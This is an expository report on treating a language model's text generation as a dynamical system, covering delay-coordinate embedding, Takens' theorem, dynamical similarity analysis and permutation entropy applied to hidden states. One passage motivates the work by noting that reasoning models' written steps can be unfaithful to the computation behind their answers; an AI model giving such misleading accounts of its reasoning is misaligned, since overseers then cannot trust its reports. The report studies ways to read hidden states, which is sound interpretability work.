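# Nonlinear time-series analysis of language models as they generate

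## What is measured when a language model's generation is treated as a time series?

Nonlinear time-series analysis is a set of methods for inferring how a system behaves from measurements taken at successive moments. It is usually applied to systems such as the weather, the heart or a turbulent fluid, where an observer can record a few quantities but does not fully know the governing equations. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text piece by piece. At each step it computes long lists of numbers, which a researcher can save as a time series. Before applying the methods to such a series, the researcher needs to know what the numbers are and how they relate to the system that produced them.

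### How a transformer produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input, called the context, consists of the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A routine then picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) summarizes this process as using the output of one step as the input of the next until an end signal appears. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and each pass through it, which produces one token, is a generation step.

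The routine can pick in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random from the model's probabilities, and a number T, the temperature, sets how widely the draws spread. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the whole loop in one line, with sₙ for the context after n tokens, z for the scores and y for the new token:

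yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T), sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has probability 0.73 at temperature T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

A network, in most current models a transformer, computes the scores. It represents each token by a vector, the token embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at every position. One part of the update, attention, draws only on the vectors at the same and earlier positions. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Anderson (2026) recorded two models in *The Geometry of Thought*. The smaller has 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 components, and the larger has 80 layers and hidden states with 8,192 components. The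 network computes the scores for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the newest token.

### Layers, training and generation

Over a whole text, the hidden states form a grid, which *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) indexes by generation step t and layer l. Either axis could be treated as time, and so could the sequence of training steps, each of which slightly changes the network's weights. Farid calls layers, training steps and generation steps the three "clocks" of a language model. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish "vertical" trajectories, which follow one token up through the layers, from "horizontal" ones, which stay at one layer and follow the newest token from step to step.

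In this report, time means generation steps, not layers or training steps. A pass through the layers has only 6 to about 100 steps by Farid's count, and the rule changes at each one because each layer has its own weights. Training runs for longer, but its data and settings change along the way. During generation the weights are fixed, so the same rule applies at every step, for as many steps as the text has tokens. Most of nonlinear dynamics was developed for this situation. Generation is also the least explored of the three; most of the studies Farid lists for it date from 2024 or later.

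### State, observable, trajectory, attractor, chaos

Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, define a dynamical system by a time index, a space of possible states and a rule that carries any state forward. The state is everything needed to determine what the system does next. The standard small example is the logistic map. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its rule is

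x' = 4x(1 − x)

where x' is the next value. From 0.3 the rule gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. Such a sequence of states is a trajectory.

An observable is any number or vector measured from the state at each step. For the logistic map, it could be x itself or just whether x exceeds one half. A single yes-or-no reading gives very little information about the state, but the longer the series of readings, the more precisely it determines the starting value. Several of the methods below use this.

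When the 4 in the rule is replaced with 2, every trajectory that starts strictly between 0 and 1 approaches 0.5. With 3.2, nearly all of them end up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. Each of these end sets is an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay on. With 4, a typical trajectory never settles and keeps visiting every part of the interval. Two trajectories that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 stay close for a while, but the gap between them doubles on average at each step, and after about twenty steps it is comparable to the width of the interval. This combination of a deterministic rule, bounded motion that never repeats, and exponential growth of small differences is called chaos. A plot of the series looks like noise, even though the rule has no random element.

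### What the state of a generating model is

Farid treats the whole context as the state of generation. With the weights fixed, the context alone determines the probabilities of the next token. Under greedy decoding, each context therefore determines the next one, just as each value in the logistic map determines the next value. Under sampling, each step adds a random draw, so generation becomes a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state.

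The context grows by one token per step, so a system whose state is the whole context can never return to an earlier state. Farid concludes that claims about loops and attractors in generation are about the most recent tokens. Jaca and colleagues instead define the state as a fixed-length window that holds the hidden states of recent tokens and drops the oldest when a new one arrives, which gives a rule on a bounded space of fixed dimension. Classical theory is easier to apply to this setup, but it describes a model only once the window is full. Jaca and colleagues set the context length to 3,096 tokens, and until a text reaches that length, nothing drops out and the state grows, as Farid describes.

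On either account, a single hidden state is an observable rather than the system's state, even though the vector is large. In a standard transformer, no later step uses the final-layer hidden state directly. It affects later steps only through the token that the decoding routine selects using it.

Recurrent neural networks, an older design, are closer to the textbook case. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes their rule as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the previous state vector sₜ₋₁ and the new input xₜ produce the new state vector sₜ. The vector has a fixed size, so the network must compress the past into it as the text arrives. A transformer keeps its whole history and often selects what to use from it later. When a recurrent network generates its own text, xₜ itself comes from sₜ₋₁, so recording the full state vector captures the system's whole state.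 *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes both designs in the same terms by allowing the state to be a matrix whose number of rows depends on time. The matrix always has one row in an ordinary recurrent network, but gains rows without limit in a transformer.

### How researchers record the series

Most recording choices concern the layer. Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, kept the final-layer hidden state for each token that a 7-billion-parameter model generated at temperature 0.6. Jaca and colleagues used greedy decoding and saved the output of every layer, which gives an array indexed by layer, token and vector component. The final layer is the most popular choice, but using it biases the recording toward next-token prediction, since its vectors are used directly to compute the scores for the next token.

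A researcher can record the hidden states while the model generates or recover them afterwards. Anderson recovered them afterwards to avoid ambiguities in what the software returns at each step. The model first generated a completion of up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. Anderson then ran it once over the prompt and completion together with teacher forcing, in which the program supplies the existing token at each position regardless of what the model would have predicted. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, this single pass yields the hidden states for all positions. Anderson gives index 0 to the hidden state at the last prompt token and index t to the one at the t-th generated token. Off-by-one errors are easy to make because the model computes the hidden state at index t after processing generated token t, so that state influences the choice of token t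 + 1. A recording made during generation also tends to end one hidden state earlier, because generation stops before the model processes the last token.

The second pass takes little time compared with generation. *PRISM* (2026) reports timings for 256 school mathematics problems on one graphics processor. A single teacher-forced scoring of the reference answers took 8.9 seconds, and greedy generation of new answers took 556.7 seconds. The generated answers contained about twice as many tokens, so the ratio of roughly 63 overstates the per-token difference. Most of the difference arises because generation needs about 209 sequential passes for each answer, while teacher forcing needs one. A second pass also works on text from another model or a person, which makes comparison series easy to produce.

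### Hidden states as a function of the text

A transformer's hidden states can be recorded after the text is generated because, apart from rounding, the text and the weights determine them. With the weights fixed, the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*). Sampling affects the hidden states only through the tokens it selects.

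The text can also be recovered from the vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, no two different texts give the same sequence of hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski say these conditions hold for the small model GPT-2. Their search procedure exactly recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token passages from GPT-2's final layer. They also compared it with the algorithm published with the proof on 100 passages, and that algorithm recovered all of them.

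A transformer therefore has no private memory separate from the text. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. The model cannot pick a number at random and keep it hidden, because anything it carries forward must follow from the text so far. Any statistic of the hidden states is likewise, in principle, a statistic of the text, so tests of validity should include comparison with simpler text-only measures. The vectors add the arrangement that the weights impose on the text, in which two passages with no words in common may lie close together and one small word may move the series a long way.

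Mozer and colleagues describe latent-thought models, which feed internal vectors back as input for several steps before they output the next token. Those steps produce no text, so the visible text is no longer a step-by-step record of the process.

Rounding can change the text a model generates, even under greedy decoding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests a processor handles together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of these conditions. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the lengths of its answers varied by about 9,000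 tokens. At one point where two runs diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 percent in one run, and 46.64 and 46.65 percent in the other. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on those problems disappeared.

The second pass may also recover vectors that differ slightly from the live ones, because programs usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens during generation instead of recomputing them. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) found in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that they always led to different texts in three open models in 16-bit arithmetic, and that no token changed in 32-bit arithmetic. A teacher-forced pass holds the text fixed, so no token can change. Any small differences in the vectors are harmless for a coarse statistic but serious for a method that tracks how tiny differences grow. *Accelerating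 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that reduces the problem by giving bit-identical results even across different types of processor.

### The four tools and the reason for using them

Delay-coordinate embedding reconstructs a system's state from several successive values of an observable, though its theorems may not apply to a generating model. Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of how values are ordered by size within short stretches of a series. It is low when a few orderings dominate and high when all occur equally often. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Recurrence analysis plots on a square grid every pair of times at which the trajectory was in nearly the same place, then measures the lines and blocks that the points form.

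The demand for such readings comes mostly from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Pham and colleagues argue that these chains are too long for people to check (they cut theirs off at 32,000 tokens) and that length alone is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. The written steps can also be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect the computation that led to the answer. The hidden states are part of that computation whether or not the words describe it correctly. Although they are a function of the text, a reader cannot see from the text what the model computes from it.

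A language model is also unusually easy to measure. A transformer, in Farid's words, can be "run millions of times, observed completely and differentiated exactly", whereas a neuroscientist records only a small share of the cells in a brain and a meteorologist cannot run the same week of weather twice. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input form a matrix called the Jacobian, which shows directly how a small disturbance grows or shrinks, so researchers don't have to estimate this from a noisy record.

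In practice, the Jacobian of an attention layer over a whole sequence can be too large to build. For 1,000 tokens with 4,096 components each, it would have about 17 trillion entries. Jaca and colleagues computed exact Jacobians for the parts of the network that treat each token separately. For attention, they instead started with a random disturbance, used automatic differentiation to push it forward through the layer and pull it back, and repeated this 50 times, until the disturbance lined up with the direction that the layer stretches most.

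## Can delay-coordinate embedding reconstruct the state of a generating model?

A hidden state is only an observable of a generating transformer. Delay-coordinate embedding is meant to reconstruct the full state from such an observable by using its earlier values in place of the unrecorded quantities. Whether this works for a language model depends on how the model selects tokens and how much past text fits in its context.

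### Delay vectors and the Hénon map

Let s(t) be a single number measured at step t. The delay vector at step t is

v(t) = (s(t), s(t − τ), s(t − 2τ), …, s(t − (m − 1)τ))

The embedding dimension m is the number of values in the vector, and the delay τ is the number of steps between consecutive values. "Embedding" here means a faithful copy of one set inside a larger space and is unrelated to token embeddings.

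The Hénon map, a standard example of chaos, has a state with two variables:

x(t + 1) = 1 − 1.4 x(t)² + y(t)

y(t + 1) = 0.3 x(t)

Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the first five values of x are 0, 1, −0.4, 1.076 and −0.741. A researcher who records only x cannot predict the next value from the current one alone. After x = 0.5, for example, the next value is 0.83 if the value before 0.5 was 0.6, and 0.47 if it was −0.6. Two successive values of x recover the state exactly, because shifting the second equation by one step gives y(t) = 0.3 x(t − 1). The delay vector (x(t), x(t − 1)) is therefore the state with its second coordinate rescaled.

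### Takens' theorem

The Hénon map is an easy case because y is only a rescaled earlier x. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that delays work far more generally, even when the equations are unknown. Suppose the states form a compact manifold of dimension d, which is a smooth, bounded shape without edges, such as a circle (d = 1) or the surface of a ball (d = 2). Suppose also that the rule and the observable are smooth, and that the rule has a smooth inverse. If m > 2d, then for a generic rule and observable, different states give different delay vectors, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions.

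The factor of two comes from crossings. A closed curve in a plane may cross itself, and a small push only moves the crossing, but in three-dimensional space even a tiny push separates the two strands. A crossing among delay vectors means that two different states produce the same vector, and in more than 2d dimensions such crossings typically disappear.

In Takens' theorem, "generic" means that the pairs of rule and observable that work form an open and dense set. A pair that works still works after any small enough change, and an arbitrarily small change can fix a pair that fails. This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because an open and dense set of points on a line can have an arbitrarily small total length. Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli therefore proved a version in 1991 that holds for "almost every" observable, meaning that any smooth observable works with probability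 one after a polynomial in the state variables with random coefficients is added to it.

Their version also covers fractal attractors. The condition is still m > 2d, but d is now the attractor's box-counting dimension, the exponent that describes how fast the number of boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. A large system with thousands of variables may settle on an attractor of dimension two or three, and then a handful of delays is enough.

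Natural observables can still be exceptions. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, has an attractor shaped like a butterfly's two wings. Its equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, which swaps the wings but leaves z unchanged. A record of z alone therefore cannot show which wing the system is on, however many delays the vector has. The choice of the delay τ can also cause failures. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) lists among Takens' conditions that no periodic orbit may have a period of τ, 2τ and so on up to mτ. For example, a pendulum measured exactly once per period always gives the same reading.

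Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016) explain in *Stabilizing Embedology* that a successful embedding preserves the number and types of fixed points, the attractor's dimension and the Lyapunov exponents. It need not preserve distances. Nearby states may have delay vectors that are far apart, and distant states may have delay vectors that are close together, in which case a little noise in the record can cause a large error in the reconstructed state. Eftekhari and colleagues worked out when the delay map approximately preserves distances. Longer delay vectors usually improve the reconstruction in fairly predictable systems, but in highly unpredictable ones the improvement soon levels off, and even very long vectors may not give a stable reconstruction. Recurrence plots and the correlation dimension both depend on distances, so they need more than a one-to-one correspondence between states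 and delay vectors.

### How to choose the delay and the dimension

In theory almost any delay τ works, but with real data the choice matters. García, Félix and colleagues (2020) describe two problems in *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders*. If τ is too small, successive entries in each delay vector are nearly equal, so the vectors crowd along a diagonal line. If τ is too large, the entries are almost unrelated and the reconstructed shape becomes very complicated. A common way to choose τ is to compute the mutual information between s(t) and s(t − τ), which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other, and to use the delay at which it first reaches a minimum.

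This problem arises mainly from sampling a continuous process very often. A language model generates text in discrete steps, one token at a time, so τ = 1 is the natural starting point, as it is for the Hénon map. No single delay suits every timescale in a text, though, since grammar links words a few tokens apart and a topic may last for hundreds.

Researchers most often choose m by the method of false nearest neighbours. For each delay vector, they find the closest other vector in the record and compare the measurements that follow the two. If these measurements differ by much more than the vectors did, the vectors were close only because m was too small, and the neighbour is false. In the Hénon example with m = 1, two moments with x = 0.5 have identical delay vectors, but the next values are 0.83 and 0.47, so the moments are false neighbours. With m = 2, the vectors are (0.5, 0.6) and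 (0.5, −0.6), which are no longer close. Researchers raise m until almost no false neighbours remain.

The false-nearest-neighbours method usually stops well below Takens' bound. For the Lorenz system, Takens' theorem requires seven delays and the 1991 version five, but false neighbours disappear at three. *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (Śpiewak, 2026) gave the first rigorous explanation of this. For long, noise-free records of sufficiently chaotic systems, the method stops between the dimension of the set that the trajectory typically visits and one more than the dimension of the whole state space. For the Hénon map with certain chaotic parameter values, it returns two.

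A newer, probabilistic embedding theorem explains why these smaller values work. When m exceeds the dimension of the typically visited set, crossings may exist, but a typical trajectory has zero probability of landing on one. This is enough for prediction because, with unlimited data, averaging the vectors that followed similar delay vectors in the past gives the correct next vector at almost every point.

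A low value of m does not by itself prove that the dynamics are simple. In Śpiewak's example, a rule leaves every state unchanged. The readings never change, so the method finds no false neighbours and returns m = 1, even if the possible states fill a high-dimensional space. A model that has begun to repeat a single token could give a low value for a similar reason. Śpiewak's theorems also don't cover noisy records or specify how long a record must be.

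### Do generating models meet the conditions?

Takens' theorem assumes a deterministic rule, a state of fixed finite dimension, smoothness, and a bounded set of states that the trajectory keeps revisiting. How closely text generation meets these conditions depends on the generation method.

| Way of generating | Deterministic? | State of fixed size? | Smooth rule? | Bounded set that the trajectory revisits? |
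|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, greedy, growing context | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transformer, greedy, fixed window | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a repeating cycle |
| Transformer, sampling | No | Only with a fixed window | No | Only with a fixed window |
| Recurrent network, greedy | Yes | Yes | No, it jumps when the token changes | Usually |
| Soft-token loop, fixed window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

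Greedy decoding with a growing context is deterministic as long as the arithmetic is reproducible, but a context that keeps growing has no attractor and no fixed dimension d to use in the condition m > 2d. The choice of observable determines what a fixed number of delays can recover. A token embedding depends only on the newest token, so m successive embeddings recover only the last m tokens. A final-layer hidden state is the better choice because it depends on the whole context.

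The rule is not smooth either, because contexts are strings of tokens and no context lies between two that differ in one token. If the two leading tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a slight change in the scores doesn't change the text. The text changes only when the second score overtakes the first, and then it changes by a whole token.

If a model decodes greedily and sees only the last L tokens, its text must eventually become periodic, because there are finitely many possible windows and everything after a repeated window repeats too. With a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window, there are eight possible windows, so one must recur within eight steps. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and the 3,096-token window that Jaca and colleagues used, there are roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. That is too many for the guarantee to matter in practice, although greedy decoding often falls into a loop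 much sooner.

In this argument, the state is the tokens in the window, which is correct if the model recomputes everything from them at each step. If it instead reuses stored vectors for earlier tokens, as in the scheme of Jaca and colleagues, those vectors depend partly on tokens that have left the window. The state is then the set of stored vectors, which can still take only finitely many values because computers store numbers with limited precision.

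A finite set has dimension zero, so even m = 1 satisfies the condition m > 2d. Almost any real-valued observable takes a different value for every window, so in principle one perfectly precise number identifies the state. But this is true for any finite set under any rule, so we learn nothing about the dynamics from it. Identifying the state this way also requires more precision than a recording has. The model that Jaca and colleagues used has hidden states with 1,536 components. At 16 bits each, one vector can take at most about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ values, far fewer than the number of windows. Distinguishing every possible window would take at least three successive vectors. But nearly all of those windows are gibberish that no model would write, so one vector may still identify each text that occurs.

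Delay embedding works well on a computer simulation of the Hénon map, even though the simulation also has finitely many states and must eventually repeat. Its rounding steps are tiny compared with the attractor, and states a few rounding steps apart behave almost identically for a while. Tokens have no such fine grid, so delay embedding has trouble with text more because the states are coarse than because there are finitely many of them.

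A fixed window also violates the requirement that the dynamics be invertible. Two windows that differ only in their oldest token can lead to the same next window once that token drops out, so the next window doesn't determine the previous one. The rule that maps each window to the next is invertible only on the cycle that generation finally settles into.

Many recurrent networks pass each component of the state vector through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, so the state stays bounded. If the network runs without input, or feeds a continuous output back to itself, its update rule is usually smooth, and Takens' theorem applies if the rule also has an inverse. When the network generates text, choosing a token introduces the same jumps as in a transformer. A researcher who records the full state vector doesn't need to reconstruct it. Delay coordinates help when only part of the state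 is recorded, as is usual in brain recordings.

**Soft-token loops.** In a soft-token loop, the model receives the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings instead of the embedding of one chosen token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the next input is 0.73 times the first embedding plus 0.27 times the second. A slight change in the scores therefore changes the input only slightly, and the input always stays in the region between the fixed embeddings. Of the setups in the table, this one brings a transformer closest to the theorem's conditions, although dropping the oldest vector may still leave the rule without an inverse.

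However, a window of 3,096 vectors with 1,536 components each has about 4.8 million dimensions, so Takens' original bound requires about 9.5 million delays. Only the 1991 version could give a usable number of delays, and only if the attractor has a low dimension. A soft-token loop also produces no ordinary text, so results from one may not carry over to normal generation.

The embedding theorem is useful when a trajectory has settled on its attractor and visits each part of it many times. A language model's fixed weights keep the rule governing its state constant, but an answer that restates a problem, works through it and stops after a few hundred tokens may never settle on an attractor.

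The embedding theorem holds for almost every observable, but the components of a hidden state are not randomly chosen observables, so any of them could be an exception. A practical check is to repeat the analysis with several observables. If each one reconstructs the same attractor, they should give the same dimension.

### Random draws and known inputs

Under sampling, the same delay vector can precede different continuations, and adding more delays never removes this uncertainty. In papers published in 1999 and 2003, Jaroslav Stark and colleagues extended Takens' theorem to systems that respond to an outside influence. If the influence is itself deterministic, delay vectors can generically recover the joint state of the system and the influence, provided m is more than twice their combined dimension.

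The theorem for random influences is closer to sampling. Richter and Schreiber, in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*, explain it for a system with the rule

ξ(n + 1) = f(ξ(n), ω(n))

where ξ is the state and ω(n) is a random symbol that arrives at step n. If m is at least 2d + 1, where d is the dimension of ξ alone, then for generic f and a generic observable the delay map is an embedding for almost every sequence of symbols. But each sequence has its own delay map. To get the state from a delay vector, a researcher needs to know which symbols arrived.

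Richter and Schreiber illustrate this with a point that turns around a center by the same angle at every step, while its distance from the center changes at random. The record contains only the point's horizontal position. If the distance were constant, two successive readings would be enough to locate the point. With random distances, the same pair of readings can come from several positions. Someone who also has the list of distances can tell these positions apart.

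In most sciences nobody has that list, so the theorem is hard to use. For a language model the list is available, because the software can save its random draws and the chosen tokens are already recorded. The theorem fits especially well when a recurrent network reads an existing text, because each token selects one of a finite number of smooth rules for updating the state vector, and the text does not depend on the network.

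When the network writes its own text, neither way of applying the theorem quite works. If the random numbers used for sampling count as the outside influence, the rule is no longer smooth. Suppose the first of two tokens has probability 0.73, and the software picks it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.73. If the random number is 0.725, a drop in the probability to 0.72 switches the token. If the tokens count as the outside influence instead, they are no longer independent of the state. For a transformer, recording the random numbers makes sampling deterministic again, but it then has the same problem as greedy decoding, where either the state grows or the rule is discontinuous.

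Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues describe the random version differently. They say that the number of delays needed increases with the dimension of the noise, and that the result fails when that dimension is infinite. The two accounts probably differ over whether the researcher already has the noise sequence or must recover it from the data. García and colleagues add that no embedding theorem exists for continuous-time systems with continuous random forcing. A single quantity recorded from such a system depends on the system's entire past, although the influence of the distant past usually fades exponentially. A finite delay vector can therefore be a good approximation, but no theorem guarantees it.

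Sometimes a time series alone is enough to infer the random input that affected it. Richter and Schreiber simulated a damped oscillator that received random kicks. A two-dimensional delay plot, made without any information about the kicks, showed clear structure when they were at least one full oscillation apart, but not when they came in quick succession. Sampling from a language model can resemble either case. When one token has nearly all the probability, the random draw rarely changes the text, so delay methods may work better on long predictable stretches than on open-ended prose.

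### What delays add to a full hidden vector

Takens' theorem applies to a single number per step, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. A researcher can stack successive hidden states in the same way, but it is less clear that this adds anything, because a final-layer hidden state already draws on every earlier token through attention.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that one hidden state cannot represent the system's state. Their main reason is that the architecture resembles a delay system, whose future depends on a stretch of its past. They also found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. They therefore compared sliding windows of 16 successive steps, and windows of 8 and 32 gave similar results.

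The architectural argument is the stronger of the two. Noisy distances could mean that a single vector lacks information, or that the distance measure gives too little weight to information the vector contains. In one variant, Jaca and colleagues averaged the vectors in each window before comparing them. Averaging reduces noise but discards the order of the steps, which a delay vector keeps.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, tested stacking on vectors of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token. Each vector has tens of thousands of components. They estimated the correlation dimension of the series from single vectors, then from stacks of three and of five. At small distances, where they measured the dimension, the correlation-integral curves kept nearly the same slope and only shifted sideways.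 At large distances the stacked curves were steeper, which they attribute to accumulated noise. They conclude that the probabilities for one token contain information about much more than that token, and that single vectors are enough to measure the dimension.

That claim is narrower than saying one vector determines the state. Du and Tanaka-Ishii define the full state as the probabilities of all future token sequences, and two contexts can have the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for what follows. For example, after "once upon a" in two different stories, "time" has a probability close to one in both, however each story continues.

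The dimension is also a poor test for such overlaps. A typical projection preserves the dimension d of a set if it keeps at least d coordinates, but keeping all points separate can take more than 2d. A figure eight, for example, is one-dimensional even though two parts of the curve share its crossing point. An unchanged dimension therefore cannot show that the single vectors keep different states apart. In addition, the study's main texts were encyclopedia articles written by people, so the series came from models processing existing text rather than generating their own.

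Stacking still helps methods that look for close pairs, because two moments count as close only if the preceding steps were also similar. This removes coincidental matches such as the one between the two stories. However, stacking 16 vectors of 1,536 components each produces a point with 24,576 coordinates, so the record becomes sparser and close pairs become rarer.

### Comparing networks with delay embeddings

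Researchers also use delay embedding to compare two networks, which does not require reconstructing either one's state exactly. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) for this purpose in 2023. DSA compares the rules by which the two networks' activity changes, whereas older methods compare the shapes that the activity traces out.

*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes the procedure. The researcher stacks successive activity vectors into a large table called a Hankel matrix and extracts its main patterns. A regression then finds the matrix that best predicts each step from the one before. This linear fit can approximate nonlinear dynamics because a long enough delay vector contains much of the information that a single activity vector lacks. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025), which presents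 a faster version, relates the procedure to Koopman theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes exactly linear when described with infinitely many suitable variables. With finitely many delays, the fit is only approximate and depends on how well the researcher tunes the delays.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the distance between networks X and Y as

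d(A_X, A_Y) = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose A_X shrinks the first coordinate to 0.9 of its value and the second to 0.5 at each step, while A_Y does the same with the coordinates swapped. Swapping the axes makes the matrices identical, so their distance is zero. If A_Y instead shrinks one coordinate to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, no rotation makes them match, and the distance is 0.4.

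The modular arithmetic study used this distance to map trained recurrent networks that had found a range of solutions to the same task. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applied DSA to networks as they learned. Neither study involved language models.

Inputs cause a problem for the original method because a single matrix A has to account for all change, including change caused by the inputs. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* constructs three systems, one with two stable resting points, one with a line of them and one with a single resting point. The inputs are chosen to give all three the same average trajectory, so no method that uses only average trajectories could tell them apart.

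A later version, InputDSA, fits the input separately. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), which credits the method to Huang and colleagues, gives the model as

V(t + δt) = A V(t) + B s(t)

where V is the network's state and s its input. The comparison then has one part for the internal dynamics and another for how inputs enter. The study applied it to recurrent networks used in reinforcement learning, where the input combined the current observation with the previous action and reward.

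That setup resembles text generation, since a language model also receives its own last choice as input. This feedback complicates the fit. If the input were a linear function of the state, s = KV, the equation would become V(t + δt) = (A + BK)V(t), and the effects of A and B could not be separated from the data. Token choice is not linear, so the problem is less severe in practice, and sampling helps because it varies the tokens independently of the state. A cleaner comparison would give both models the same existing text through teacher forcing.

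*Beyond DSA* (2026) bases its comparison on conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if an invertible change of coordinates turns one system's rule into the other's. Under Takens' theorem, a system and its delay reconstruction are conjugate.

### Sequence models that learn delay embeddings

Transformers and forecasters who use delay vectors both predict the next value from earlier ones. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether sequence models learn to construct delay embeddings when trained. They simulated 2,000 trajectories of the Lorenz system, added noise, and trained small networks to predict the next value of one of its three variables. Half of the designs were one-layer transformers. The others used a Linear Recurrent Unit, a type of state-space model, which compresses the past into a vector of fixed size. The researchers trained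 about 25 networks for each combination of design and width.

They judged the internal vectors in three ways. They trained decoders to recover the two variables withheld from the network. They checked whether each point had the same 20 nearest neighbours in the network's vectors as in the true Lorenz states. They also measured how much uncertainty about the next ten values remained given the internal vector.

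Before training, the state-space models had much better embeddings than the transformers. The state-space models' embeddings improved further during training, but the transformers' gradually came close. Better embeddings went with better predictions. The correlation with prediction quality was 0.76 for a nonlinear decoder, 0.56 for a linear one and 0.64 for the neighbour test. The state-space models also predicted slightly better overall but were more sensitive to noise.

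The experiment used one-layer networks and a smooth physical system, so it does not show that a large model does the same with language. It does suggest that stacking might add little to a transformer's vectors because attention may already have combined the useful parts of the past. However, the networks reconstructed the state of the Lorenz system that produced their input. Such an embedding is evidence about the source of the data, and it can be excellent even if the vector is a poor record of the network's own state.

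### War and Peace in shuffled order

In *Narrative as a Dynamical System*, Doxas, Meiss and colleagues (2023) applied delay embedding directly to the text of *War and Peace*. They reduced each paragraph to a single number, built delay vectors from m successive paragraphs, and measured the dimension of the resulting set as m increased. For independent random numbers, the vectors fill all m dimensions, so the measured dimension keeps rising with m. For a deterministic system, it should level off at the dimension of the attractor.

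The measured dimension leveled off near its value without delays when the paragraphs were in their original order, but kept rising when they were shuffled. Doxas and colleagues take this as a sign that the paragraphs are an observable of a dynamical system.

The result shows that the order of the paragraphs matters, but it is weak evidence for a deterministic rule. Shuffling destroys every connection between neighbouring paragraphs, including the similarity they tend to have because they describe the same scene. A random process in which each value stays close to the last would also give a lower dimension in its original order than after shuffling. The evidence is a single graph without error bars, for one novel by a human author. A better control series would keep the similarity between neighbouring paragraphs and randomize everything else.

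## What do permutation entropy and other single-channel statistics show?

Permutation entropy uses only the rank order of the values in each delay vector, whereas delay-coordinate embedding uses the exact values. Bandt and Pompe (2002) proposed it in *Permutation Entropy* as a complexity measure for any series of numbers, whether regular, chaotic or noisy. A researcher can therefore compute it for a language model without first showing that an attractor exists, although the result is harder to interpret without one.

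### How permutation entropy works

The researcher first chooses a delay τ, as for delay embedding, and an order m, the number of values to compare. Each window of m values is a delay vector written in time order. The researcher ranks the values in the window from smallest to largest, notes the resulting ordinal pattern, moves one step forward and repeats. There are m! possible patterns, which makes 6 for m = 3 and 24 for m = 4. If pattern i makes up a share pᵢ of all windows, the permutation entropy is

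H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing H by ln(m!) puts it between 0 and 1. A steadily rising series gives 0 because it has only one pattern, and a long series of independent random numbers gives a value close to 1. Bandt and Pompe recommend orders from 3 to 7. They compared only consecutive values, and other researchers added the delay later.

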